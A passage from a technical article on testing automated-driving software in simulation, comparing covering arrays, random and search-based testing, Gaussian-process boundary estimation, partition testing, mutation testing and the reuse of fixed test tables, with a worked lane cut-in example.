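| Strength 3 | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |
| Genetic search | 897–1,024 | 198 | 2 to 5 | 397 | 3 or 4 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2 to 4 | 34 | 3 or 4 |

Only strength 3 found all five crash types in both systems, but it used about 22 times as many tests as the other methods. It seems to have found the rarest crash in system 1, a collision with the vehicle ahead, because it ran more tests. Strength 3 produced this crash twice in 21,418 tests, which is no higher a rate than random testing (once in 9,780 tests, all ten sets together) or the search (five times in 9,957).

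In system 2, the covering arrays had a real advantage. The strength 3 array produced 286 frontal collisions with the second pedestrian, or 1.3% of its tests, and the strength 2 array produced one in only 978 tests. The search found none, and neither did the 9,780 random tests, which would have produced about 130 at the strength 3 rate. A likely reason is that a covering array has to include every combination of the second pedestrian's position and speed, so it contains many scenes with two pedestrians, while the random tests may have contained few.

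The search found about five times as many crashes as random testing in system 1 and almost twelve times as many in system 2. Klück and colleagues explain that it concentrated on whatever was easy to find, which in system 1 was the first pedestrian, sometimes hidden behind parked cars. It covered slightly fewer combinations than random testing did:

| Method (about 1,000 tests) | Pairs covered | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
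| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength 2 | 100% | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| Random | 79.9% | 34.1% | 10.8% | 3% |
| Genetic search, system 1 | 75.7% | 30.2% | 8.9% | 2% |

Random testing thus came fairly close to the covering array, whose main advantage is that it covers the last fifth of the pairs. The array's guarantee holds only for the values in the table, and its rows are fixed in advance, so a crash in the tenth test does not change the eleventh. Klück and colleagues suggest using covering arrays for the final assessment of a mature function and search-based testing to find failures quickly during development.

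### Random values inside the cells

Running a covering array again tests nothing new. Chip designers avoid this with coverage-driven verification, which generates fresh tests and counts what they have reached:

1. Engineers write constraints that define valid inputs.
2. A solver generates random inputs that satisfy the constraints.
3. During simulation, monitors record which "bins" each test reaches. A bin is a range of values that the engineers want to see tested, much like a cell in a test table.
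4. Engineers look for empty bins, adjust the constraints to make them more likely, and generate more tests.

The goal is to reach every bin, but teams often stop when coverage levels off or time runs out, according to *NOVA* (2025), a paper on chip verification. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015) applies the method to robots that interact with people. It recommends pseudorandom numbers, which a program can reproduce exactly from the same starting value, so engineers can repeat a failed test.

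Random generation wastes runs. *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) notes that many of the tests explore the same functions, and that senior engineers usually have to adjust the constraints by hand to cover what the tests missed. If the 18 cells of the cut-in table were equally likely, random tests would need 63 runs on average to reach them all, and many more if some cells were rare. For automated vehicles, *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) found that directed agents generated better tests and more realistic driving scenarios than random generation did.

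The tester can avoid this waste by choosing the cells systematically and only the values inside them at random. *Scenario Sampling for Cyber Physical Systems using Combinatorial Testing* (Yamada, Eberhart and colleagues) describes a tool that does this. In one example, a car is stationary, slow (up to 30) or fast (30 to 100), and each of two obstacles is in front or behind and moving forward, backward or not at all. The tool picks a pairwise selection of the 108 possible combinations of cells and draws exact positions and speeds at random from the chosen ranges. The paper leaves open how many values to draw per cell and how to handle constraints that link continuous quantities.

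In the cut-in example, only one of the 18 cells contains the strip, so each round of 18 random rows, one per cell, puts only one random point in that cell. It takes 18 rounds, or 324 runs, to reach a 96% chance of exposing the original defect. Repeating the fixed table 18 times would take the same number of runs and would not expose it. With fresh values, though, a test that fails after a software update may have failed because of the new value rather than the update.

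The cells contribute little to this result, because points scattered over the whole rectangle would work about as well. Choosing one point per cell only prevents large areas from being left untested by chance.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that draws random values according to how often they occur in real traffic, groups the dangerous ones and tests only the centre of each group. This reduces the number of runs, but the centre is an average, so it may not be dangerous itself.

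### Semi-concrete scenarios

In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues measured how much random values help. A semi-concrete scenario fixes the discrete parameters, such as the vehicle model, but leaves continuous ones, such as speed, as ranges. The tester selects the semi-concrete scenarios with a covering array and then draws random values for the continuous parameters. Birkemeyer and colleagues argue that fixed values work badly across scenarios because a speed that is representative on a straight road may not be in a sharp turn.

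The experiment used an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, and 50 faulty versions of it made by inserting random faults. A test suite's score was the share of faulty versions it detected. The baseline used values that experts had fixed for three sub-ranges of each continuous parameter. Two alternatives drew random values, one from the same sub-ranges and the other from the whole range, and each was repeated ten times.

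| Continuous values | Scenarios, strength 1 | Scenarios, strength 2 | Result at strength 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed by experts | 7 | 80 | baseline |
| Random within sub-ranges | 7 | 80 | better (p < 0.005, large effect) |
| Random within the whole range | 5 | 30 | about the same (p = 1.0) |

The last row is the most useful for someone who can run only a few tests, because it shows that 30 scenarios with random values did about as well as 80 with fixed ones. At strength 1, both random methods scored higher than the baseline, but the difference was clearly significant only for the whole range (p = 0.042, compared with 0.069 for sub-ranges).

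Birkemeyer and colleagues also tried redrawing the values if no object came into the sensor's view within ten seconds. This helped at strength 1 but made little difference at strength 2. The evidence comes from one driving function with artificial faults, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Still, random values took no extra effort here and never did worse than fixed values, so a tester needs a good reason to use fixed ones, such as a regulator wanting exactly repeatable rows.

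### Estimating the pass/fail boundary

Covering arrays and random values make no use of earlier test results. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes GUARD, a method built by Tu, Suo and colleagues that does use them. GUARD divides the whole parameter space into pass, fail and unknown regions without using cells.

GUARD uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar tests have similar safety margins. From the tests so far, the model calculates a predicted margin μ for every untested point and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. σ is small near tested points and grows with distance from them. A function called the kernel determines how quickly the similarity between tests decreases as each parameter changes.

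With a pass threshold γ, which was a distance of 1 m to other road users in the experiments, GUARD works as follows:

1. It rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1.
2. It runs 200 tests, each at the point where σ is currently largest, and fits the kernel to the results.
3. For each further test, it looks for the point with the highest value of 0.5·σ − |μ − γ|. The first term favours uncertain points, and the second favours points close to the boundary between pass and fail.
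4. It runs that test and updates the model, refitting the kernel every 50 tests.
5. When the budget is used up, it calculates the probability of a pass at any point as Φ((μ − γ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this is at least 70%, the point belongs to the pass region. If the probability of a failure is at least 70%, it belongs to the fail region. All other points are unknown.

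Suppose γ is zero, as in the cut-in, and the model predicts a margin of 2 m. If σ is 2 m, the probability of a pass is Φ(1) = 84%, and the point counts as a pass. If σ is 4 m, the probability is Φ(0.5) = 69%, which is below the required 70%, so the point stays unknown. The tester can raise this requirement, which makes the unknown region larger and the verdicts more reliable.

Tu and colleagues compared GUARD with other methods on ten scenarios, including three kinds of cut-in. Each scenario had five parameters, and every method had 1,000 tests per scenario.

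| Method | Values per parameter | Coverage | Failures recovered | Predicted passes that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 4 | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| 2-way | 30 | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| 3-way | 12 | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 6 | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | varies | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | no cells | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

(HiddenGems searches for the boundary among fixed cells. The conformal method adapts the size of its cells and judges each from several tests.)

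Coverage here is the share of the parameter space for which a method predicts a pass or a failure, correctly or not. The grid covered 87.7% of the space but correctly identified only a quarter of the failures. GUARD estimated that the same driving software failed in 18.5% of the space, with another 11.7% unknown, so assuming a pass everywhere without running any tests would have been wrong about as often as the grid's predicted passes were.

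As the number of tests rose from 200 to 1,000, the methods based on grid cells gained coverage, but their accuracy improved slowly or not at all because the cells stayed the same size. These methods did well when there were only one or two parameters.

The comparison has weaknesses. GUARD's developers, most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, ran it and chose the settings of the competing methods. The 3-way method with 12 values needs at least 12³ = 1,728 tests for a complete covering array, but the experiment allowed only 1,000. That method is also designed to trigger failures, whereas the experiment scored it on predicting the result everywhere.

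The reference used to check the predictions is also a problem, because the researchers built it by running each scenario on a fine grid and interpolating between the results. A defect narrower than the grid's steps would be missing from the reference, and interpolation produces a smooth surface, which suits a Gaussian process. GUARD's advantage over grid testing is so large that it probably holds for reasonably smooth systems, but the experiment can't show how GUARD handles sudden jumps.

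Jumps in the measured quantity are a known difficulty for this use of Gaussian processes. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes it as suitable when the quantity is at least continuous. Tu and colleagues also list the need for smoothness as a limitation, along with the reliance on a single safety measure and the lack of discrete parameters such as vehicle type.

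Even so, testing near the boundary would work well for the cut-in defect, because the strip lies right next to the boundary beyond which even a car without the defect crashes. In the tested range, this boundary runs from a gap of 10 m to one of 33.75 m. Eight tests just on its safe side, at gaps spaced less than 3 m apart, are certain to include one in the strip. Random testing over the whole rectangle would take about 280 runs to have a 95% chance of including one.

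The result would be different if the same car also failed in a small, isolated region far from the boundary, say around a gap of 50 m and a speed difference of 5 m/s. A sound car has almost 43 m to spare there. Under GUARD's rule, the algorithm would choose this point over one on the boundary only if σ were more than about 86 m, so after a few easy passes nearby it would never return to the area. The tester gets a precise boundary but gives up most of the search for unexpected failures in the "safe" area.

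### Searching for the worst cases

Search methods such as the genetic algorithm look for failures rather than a boundary. They find many failures, but these may all be alike. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured how well the failures found by search represent the whole failure region.

Their searches optimised several measures at once. For an automated parking system, these were the distance to a pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest point. A test is Pareto-optimal if no other test is worse for the car on one measure and at least as bad on the other. With two measures, the Pareto-optimal results form a curve, while the results that count as failures fill an area. The better the search works, the more its tests gather along that curve, leaving the rest of the failure area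 unexplored.

To check this, Sorokin and colleagues first ran tests on an even grid and kept those that failed as a reference. For each method, they then calculated the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure the method had found. They tested the parking system and a program that recognises handwritten digits, using three definitions of failure for each. Random testing covered the failures better than the genetic algorithm NSGA-II in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. Rewarding NSGA-II for diverse tests reduced its disadvantage by 52.1% on average, but neither this version nor a swarm-based search beat random testing.

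The parking scenario had only three parameters, so random tests could easily spread across it. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that random sampling becomes less effective with many parameters because critical scenarios are so sparse. Its method makes small changes to known scenarios while this keeps producing critical ones, and moves to unexplored regions when it produces fewer. It generated 56% more critical scenarios on average than earlier search methods.

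Newer comparisons on other kinds of system are more favourable to search:

- *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) sorted failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. Search and random testing were about equal when the models answered questions about a scene. When they wrote captions, search reached up to 3.6 times as many clusters.
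- *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports an average coverage of 78% for both its diversified search and random sampling, but the search found substantially more failures.

These studies measure clusters of failures rather than distances between inputs, so they do not directly contradict Sorokin and colleagues. But they suggest that a search can find more failures without losing variety if its designers make variety part of its goal. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) did this with a Gaussian process and found both failure regions in a two-dimensional test problem.

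The choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. If the tester searches the cut-in rectangle for the smallest safety margin, the search moves toward a gap of 10 m and a speed difference of 15 m/s, where every car crashes, and the tester learns nothing about the defect. Searching for the largest shortfall from the margin that the braking formula predicts would be better. But the shortfall is zero everywhere outside the handover band, so results there don't show which way to move. Only about 5% of random starting points would fall where a car without the defect avoids the collision and the shortfall is visible.

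When a search finds nothing, the tester learns little. Klück and colleagues point out that the outcome is then unspecified, because the search guarantees no particular coverage. After running a complete covering array, the tester at least knows which combinations passed.

### Dividing the budget

The methods miss different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a covering array over the influential parameters and tests at the edges of the cells. It then adds random tests, placing more in high-risk cells, and requires a minimum number for each malfunction under study.

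With 50 runs for the cut-in, a tester could use 18 for a pairwise array that includes weather, light and vehicle type. Another 16 could test each of the eight points along the boundary once dry and once in rain. The last 16 could be random points in the area that looks safe, with the other parameters also drawn at random. The boundary tests would certainly expose both the original defect and the one that needs rain. If the defect also required a truck, the tester would have to repeat the boundary tests with trucks, which would bring them to 32 runs and leave none for random tests. If an island of failures covers 1% of the area that looks safe, 16 random tests have a 15% chance of finding it.

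## Judging how useful a single test is

A test is useful if its result can change what the tester believes about the system. For that, a faulty system must be more likely to fail the test than a sound one. If both would pass or both would fail, the tester learns nothing, however dangerous or realistic the situation is.

### What one result changes

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It works with odds, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

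odds of a defect after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(result if the defect is present) / P(result if it is absent)

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the car has the original cut-in defect, the slow reaction at gaps from 22 m up to 25 m. Only a crash that a sound car would have avoided counts as a failure. Defective and sound cars both pass all 18 rows, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

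Random tests do better. The strip where the defect causes a crash covers about 1.1% of the rectangle, so a defective car has about a 98.9% chance of passing one random test and about a 34% chance of passing a hundred. A sound car always passes. If the odds of a defect were even before testing, then after 100 passes the odds that the car is defective are 0.34 to 1, which is a probability of about 25%.

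| Tests, all passed | Chance that a defective car passes them all | Probability of the defect afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 18 rows | 100% | 50% |
| 100 random tests | 34% | 25% |
| 100 random tests, comparing the safety margin with the braking formula | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One test at a gap of 24 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s | 0% | 0% |

The margin comparison does better because it reveals the slow reaction on almost 5% of the rectangle, including places where the car doesn't crash.

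How useful a test is depends on the decision to be made. If the manufacturer will release the car only when the probability of the defect is below 1%, lowering it from 50% to 25% doesn't change the decision. Getting it below 1% takes 429 random tests, or 95 with the margin comparison.

The figure of 50% for the 18 rows assumes that the tester knows where the defect would be. A tester who suspects a strip of this size and shape but doesn't know where it is would give the grid a 16% chance of hitting it. The passes then lower the probability that the defect exists to about 46%, and passing 18 random tests would lower it to 45%. So a row can be useful given what the tester knows when choosing it, even if it later turns out that it could not have found the defect.

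The same calculation applies to failures. Suppose a simulator glitch makes a car without the defect fail a row 5% of the time, while a car with the defect always fails it. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 20. A tester who started at 50% should now be 95% sure of the defect, but one who started at 1% should be only 17% sure, and should rerun the row before asking anyone to look for a bug.

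Repeating a test multiplies the likelihood ratios only if the runs are independent. If a faulty handover goes wrong in 90% of runs at 24 m, one pass lowers the probability of a fault from 50% to 9%, and a second lowers it to 1%. If instead there is a 10% chance that the simulator doesn't model the handover at all, the first pass also lowers the probability to 9%, but a thousand more passes don't lower it further.

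### Tests that no car could pass

Li and colleagues call a failure a false rejection if the vehicle could not have handled the situation within its normal capabilities. Under the criterion "no collision", every car would fail four of the 18 cut-in rows.

Methods that search for crashes are especially prone to this, because making a crash unavoidable is the easiest way to produce one. Li and colleagues gathered figures from earlier studies on how many of the accidents were not the tested car's fault:

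| Method | Accidents | Not attributable to the tested car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other vehicles start at random places and keep a constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles react to the tested car | 192 | 151 (78.6%) |
| DriveFuzz, in which other vehicles follow preset paths | 31 | 10 (32.3%) |
| Other vehicles trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 256–290 | 5.9–36.7% |
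| Random starting positions from the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 (24.0%) |

A developer who investigated all 192 of AV-Fuzzer's accidents would have examined nearly four crashes caused by other vehicles for each one caused by the car being tested.

It is better, though, to ask whether a sound vehicle could have avoided the collision than to ask who was to blame. Filtering by blame would also discard the crash in Tempe, where the pedestrian was jaywalking but the car had room to stop. Li and colleagues are stricter and recommend short scenarios in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else obeys the rules. Testers can then calculate which cases are passable, but these scenarios leave out rule-breakers, whom a car will certainly meet.

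Changing the pass criterion can also make an impossible row useful. At a speed difference of 15 m/s and a gap of 30 m, a sound car hits the slower car ahead at 6.7 m/s, while a car that reacts after 1.8 s hits it at 13.7 m/s. If the criterion is "no impact faster than 7 m/s", the sound car passes and the one that reacts late fails.

### Tests that are too easy

The opposite error is false acceptance, a pass that gives no evidence of good driving because the test was too easy or the oracle too loose. In Li and colleagues' example, a car approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive straight through, so a reckless car would pass as well.

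A car can often pass a merging test even if it ignores the other vehicle. Suppose the two approach the merge point at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 m of it at the same time. If their distances from the point differ by more than 10 m, the tested car passes without having to react. Li and colleagues therefore call a test irrelevant if the car could pass it without changing its speed.

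All 18 cut-in rows satisfy that rule, since a car that never braked would always run into the slower one. Some are still very easy to pass. At d = 5 and g = 60, a car can take up to 11.6 s to react without crashing, compared with 1.17 s at d = 10 and g = 20. A pass in the easier row rules out hardly any plausible defect, although the measured margin could still reveal one.

An oracle that checks only safety can be too loose, because a car can avoid most collisions by staying still. Li and colleagues want tests to check progress as well.

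### Whether cells beat random tests

Dividing the parameter space into cells and testing each one looks more thorough than placing the same number of tests at random. Software researchers call the two approaches partition testing and random testing. Let θ be the share of the whole space on which the system fails, θᵢ the share of cell i on which it fails, n the total number of tests and nᵢ the number in cell i. If the tester picks points at random within the space or within each cell, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

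random: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos ran simulations and found almost no difference between partition testing and random testing. With 25 cells and one test in each, 32 random tests were enough to match partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, suspected that the model was unfair to partition testing, so they varied the proportion of cells with many failures, the failure rates, and how uniform each cell was. Partition testing was more effective in every case, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

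They then built models in which failures were concentrated in "hidden" cells that random inputs seldom reach. With 24 hidden cells and one exposed cell, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden cell had at least a 1% chance of consisting entirely of failures. If that chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Making the cells much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

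Hamlet and Taylor concluded that cells help when they put extra tests where failures are likely, and that it matters much less whether all the cases in a cell behave alike. Testers who spend their effort on defining equivalence classes are therefore working on the less important property. If an engineer distrusts the sensor handover, a cell drawn around it is more useful than a dozen well-defined cells that contain no failures.

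Weyuker and Jeng explained the simulations mathematically in 1991. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews their analysis and later work. Partition testing does well when some cell has a high density of failures, and poorly when the failures are in cells that get too few tests. If all cells have the same size and the same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing, and the two are equal if the failures are spread evenly.

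To illustrate each case, suppose the system fails on 10% of the space and the tester has two tests, one for cell A and one for cell B.

| Cells | Failure rate in A | Failure rate in B | Random testing | Partition testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal halves, failures spread evenly | 10% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Equal halves, all failures in A | 20% | 0% | 19% | 20% |
| A is 10% of the space and contains all failures | 100% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
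| A is 90% of the space and contains all failures | 11.1% | 0% | 19% | 11.1% |

In the last case, the tester spends half the budget on a tenth of the space, which happens to be sound.

The cut-in table has a mild version of this problem. Testing one random point in each of its 18 cells finds the defect with a probability of 16%, compared with 17.5% for 18 points scattered over the whole rectangle. The table does worse because each cell gets one test regardless of size, so the cell containing the strip gets 5.6% of the tests despite having 6.7% of the area. Dividing the rectangle into 18 equal cells raises the probability to 18.4%.

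Chen and Yu generalised the equal-cells result to cells of any size. If the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. They also proved that no other allocation has this guarantee. The gain is usually small. In experiments with planted errors in published programs, running one test in each of a set of equal cells beat random testing by about 7.5% on average, with gains ranging from statistically insignificant to 27%.

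Testers who know something about where failures are likely can do better than proportional allocation. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, show that moving tests to cells with higher failure rates never lowers the chance of finding a failure. The tester needs only a ranking of the cells, not their failure rates, and can base it on past failures or the complexity of the software involved. Chan, Chen and Tse don't recommend putting every test in the top-ranked cell, because a system may have several faults in different places.

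Dividing tests into cells adds little reassurance when every test passes. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one passed test in each of 100 cells gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, unless testing by cell is much better than random testing.

### Planting faults to measure a table

The likelihood ratio depends on how a faulty system would behave, which the tester normally doesn't know. Mutation testing deals with this by making faulty systems on purpose, as Birkemeyer and colleagues did with their cruise control. A mutant is a copy of the software with one small artificial fault. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original software. Some mutants are equivalent, which means no test could detect the change. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the table kills.

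For the cut-in table, the tester could make 48 mutants of a sound car. Each mutant reacts after 1.8 s when the gap is within a certain 3 m band, and the bands start at every metre from 10 m to 57 m. The 12 mutants whose bands start at 46 m or more never crash at speed differences up to 15 m/s, so they are equivalent to the sound car as far as collisions go. The table's 18 rows kill seven of the other 36, which gives a mutation score of 19% even though the table has 100% cell coverage.

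Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argues that mutants of driving software should have faults in the messages between modules, not in the code of one module. For example, a mutant might delete a detected vehicle from the perception module's output between seconds 2 and 3 of a run. The faults to plant come from a hazard analysis. Shin distinguishes a weak kill, in which the steering or throttle changes but safety does not, from a strong kill, in which the mutant breaks a safety rule that the original software kept. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

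Shin suggests treating a mutant as equivalent if no test in the table kills it even weakly. This saves computing time but can hide the faults that the table misses. The mutant with the real cut-in defect drives identically to the sound car in all 18 rows, so Shin's rule would drop it as equivalent, along with 34 others. Of these 35 mutants, 26 can cause crashes. Dropping all 35 would raise the score to 54%. A tester should use the rule only with a much larger set of tests than the table being judged.

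The method also assumes that a test that catches simple planted faults will catch complicated real ones. Researchers call this the coupling effect and have confirmed it for conventional software, but according to Shin, nobody has yet established it for driving systems.

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted faults to check whether covering more cells finds more faults. Their simulated car had to reach a target on a small road network with parked and moving vehicles. They described each randomly generated map by three distances, such as the distance from start to target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 cells. One method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that fell in a cell that was still empty. The other ran every map it generated until it had used the same amount of computing time. Both ran each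 map seven times with a different fault each time, such as halving the range at which the car could see road markings or making it look in the wrong direction while overtaking.

| Average of five repetitions | Guided by coverage | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Faults found by the whole set of maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
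| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Covering more than twice as many cells produced slightly better maps but revealed no additional faults. In another experiment, where coverage ranged from about 38% to 68%, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

This is weak evidence against coverage, because Hawkins and Alexander had to pick faults that were easy to detect. The car was so immature that about a third of runs without a planted fault had an accident, so they left out 13 subtler faults whose effects would have been hidden by these accidents. They counted a run as finding a fault if the faulty code ran and any accident happened. By that measure, 64% to 72% of runs found their fault, so an accident was only about twice as likely with a planted fault as without one. A tester who thought there was a 50% chance of a fault should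 therefore raise that to roughly two thirds after one such accident. Their simulator could repeat a run exactly, so they could have made a cleaner comparison by running the unmodified car on the same map and counting only new accidents.

Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software, where the remaining faults appear only in unusual situations. This seems plausible and fits the one clear difference in their data. The two faults that appear only during overtaking showed up in 16 percentage points more of the coverage-guided runs, while the difference for the other faults was 3 to 6 points.

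### Removing and adding rows

Planted faults also tell the tester which rows to keep. A workable procedure is:

1. List the faults worth finding, with a rough probability and severity for each. Hamlet and Taylor suggest starting with code that has failed before, code that someone changed late, code by the least experienced programmer, and code that makes an engineer uneasy.
2. Build a mutant for each fault, and run every row on all the mutants and on a sound reference, such as the braking formula. Repeat runs with small margins.
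3. If the reference fails a row, change the pass criterion or remove the row.
4. If no mutant fails a row, try a tighter oracle first. If that doesn't help, mark the row for removal.
5. If several rows kill the same mutants for the same reason, keep one or two.
6. For each surviving mutant, look for a row that kills it, and add that row.
7. Spend what is left of the budget on random tests. Give each new test to the cell with the fewest tests for its size.

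Step 5 can save a lot of work. Li and colleagues describe a test generator whose 330 scenarios included 52 accidents. Only four were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. Removing duplicates doesn't have to weaken a table. NIST summarises a 2022 study by Birkemeyer and colleagues in which choosing scenarios by the combinations they covered significantly reduced testing effort without lowering the mutation score.

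In the cut-in table, step 3 removes the four unavoidable rows, or gives them a limit on impact speed. Among the other 14, only three kill any of the 36 mutants: 10 m at 5 m/s, 20 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 15 m/s. The tester can replace the remaining 11 with rows closer to the limit:

| Gap (m) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 43 | 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
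| Speed difference (m/s) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

These 14 rows kill all 36 mutants, including the one with the real defect, which crashes at 23 m. The mutation score rises from 19% to 100% with no extra runs.

The new table is good at finding slow reactions near the limit because the tester built it from mutants with slow reactions. It no longer has the row at 50 m and 5 m/s, which no mutant failed, so it would miss an unrelated fault there that the old table would have found. A tester who removes an easy row because the car passes harder ones is assuming that the car is rational, and five of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested were not.

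A tester can limit this risk by running the removed rows in a cheap simulator instead of deleting them, and by using the four runs saved in step 3 for random tests far from the limit. The tester also needs to update the list of mutants whenever a real failure resembles none of them. Rows become less useful once developers have tuned the software to pass them.

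## Reusing a fixed table on new systems and versions

Suppose the developers discover the original cut-in defect with the 63-row table, because the row at a gap of 22.5 m and a speed difference of 10 m/s ends in a crash. They change the distance at which the car switches sensors and rerun the table. Every row now gives the same verdict as it would for a car with no defect, so they release the update. But the handover is as slow as before, and now happens at gaps of 28 to 31 m instead of 22 to 25 m.

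At g = 30 and d = 10, the updated car needs 18 + 8.3 = 26.3 m and passes. To find where it fails, set the gap it needs equal to 30 m:

1.8·d + d²/12 = 30, which gives d = 11.0 m/s.

At this gap, a car without the defect can avoid a crash at speed differences up to 13.9 m/s, so the defect causes avoidable crashes between 11.0 and 13.9 m/s. At d = 12, for example, the defective car hits the slower car at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h).

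| Gap | Updated car avoids a collision up to | Sound car avoids a collision up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 m | 10.5 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
| 30 m | 11.0 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| 31 m | 11.3 m/s | 14.2 m/s |

The whole strip now lies between the tested speed differences of 10 and 15 m/s, so a pass or fail verdict from any row at 5, 10 or 15 m/s can't reveal it, however small the gap steps are. The strip still covers about 1.1% of the rectangle, so the car is no safer than before. Without needing to cheat, the developers adjusted the car until its failures fell between the rows.

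A tester who compares the measurements with the previous version's will still see that something is wrong. At a gap of 30 m, the safety margin falls from 22.9 to 18.9 m at d = 5 and from 11.7 to 3.7 m at d = 10. At d = 15, where a collision is unavoidable, the impact speed rises from 6.7 to 13.7 m/s.

The 14 rows near the limit of what a sound car can manage do better. One of them, at 29 m and 12 m/s, ends in a crash because the updated car needs 33.6 m there. Rows like this stay useful longer because a software update doesn't change the braking physics that set the limit. But they can still miss a defect. If the update had also narrowed the band to 30–31.5 m, the band would have fallen between the rows at 29 and 32 m.

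### Three versions of a lane-change system

*Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simulated motorway car that changes lanes behind another car. The simulation left out sensing, so every difference came from planning and control. The logical scenario had five parameters: the speeds of both cars (80 to 130 km/h each), the other car's starting position (0 to 500 m ahead) and starting time (0 to 5 s), and the delay before the lane change (0 to 5 s).

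They compared three versions of the system:

- System A plans to stay at least 0.5 s behind the other car.
- System B is the same but plans for 1.2 s. At 100 km/h, that is 33 m instead of 14 m.
- System C is system B with gentler speed control, a change a developer might make for comfort. As a result, the car follows its planned speed more slowly.

For each version, a genetic algorithm ran 400 simulations to find the lane change with the smallest safety margin. The margin was the actual distance minus a safe distance derived from the Vienna road traffic convention. The researchers then ran each of the three resulting tests on all three systems.

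| Margin in metres | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test found for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Test found for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Test found for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

Each system had its lowest margin in the test generated for it. System A can come 14 m closer than the safe distance, yet it passes the worst tests found for B and C, with 20 m to spare in the test for C.

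The results also support a more favourable view of reuse. Developers who built the systems in the order A, B, C and kept rerunning the first test would have caught C's fault, though they would have underestimated it by about a metre. The three tests together expose both faulty systems. So the experiment shows that a single good test can become useless on another version, but not that a broad collection of old tests would. Hauer and colleagues conclude only that the quality of a reused test is unknown until someone justifies it, for example by showing that the driving behaviour hasn't changed.

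A reused test can also stop testing its intended manoeuvre. In another of their examples, a car moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. The developers make the planner more cautious, and on the rerun the car stays in its lane because the planner rejects the gap as too narrow. The test passes, but the car might still keep too little distance whenever it does change lanes.

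The paper recommends keeping the logical scenario and generating new concrete scenarios from it for each system. This takes more work than rerunning old rows. In the experiment, one simple lane change required 400 simulations for each version. A search of that size can still miss the worst case, which is why the paper calls system B only "seemingly" safe.

### Recorded drives as tests

Some developers record real traffic, select the critical moments and replay them in simulation for each new vehicle. However, whether a moment is critical depends on the vehicle or driver in it. For example, if a car cuts in 35 m ahead while travelling 12 m/s slower, a human driver who reacts after 1.8 s and brakes at 6 m/s² avoids it by 1.4 m, which looks like a near miss in the recording. The sound automated car has 11 m to spare in the same situation.

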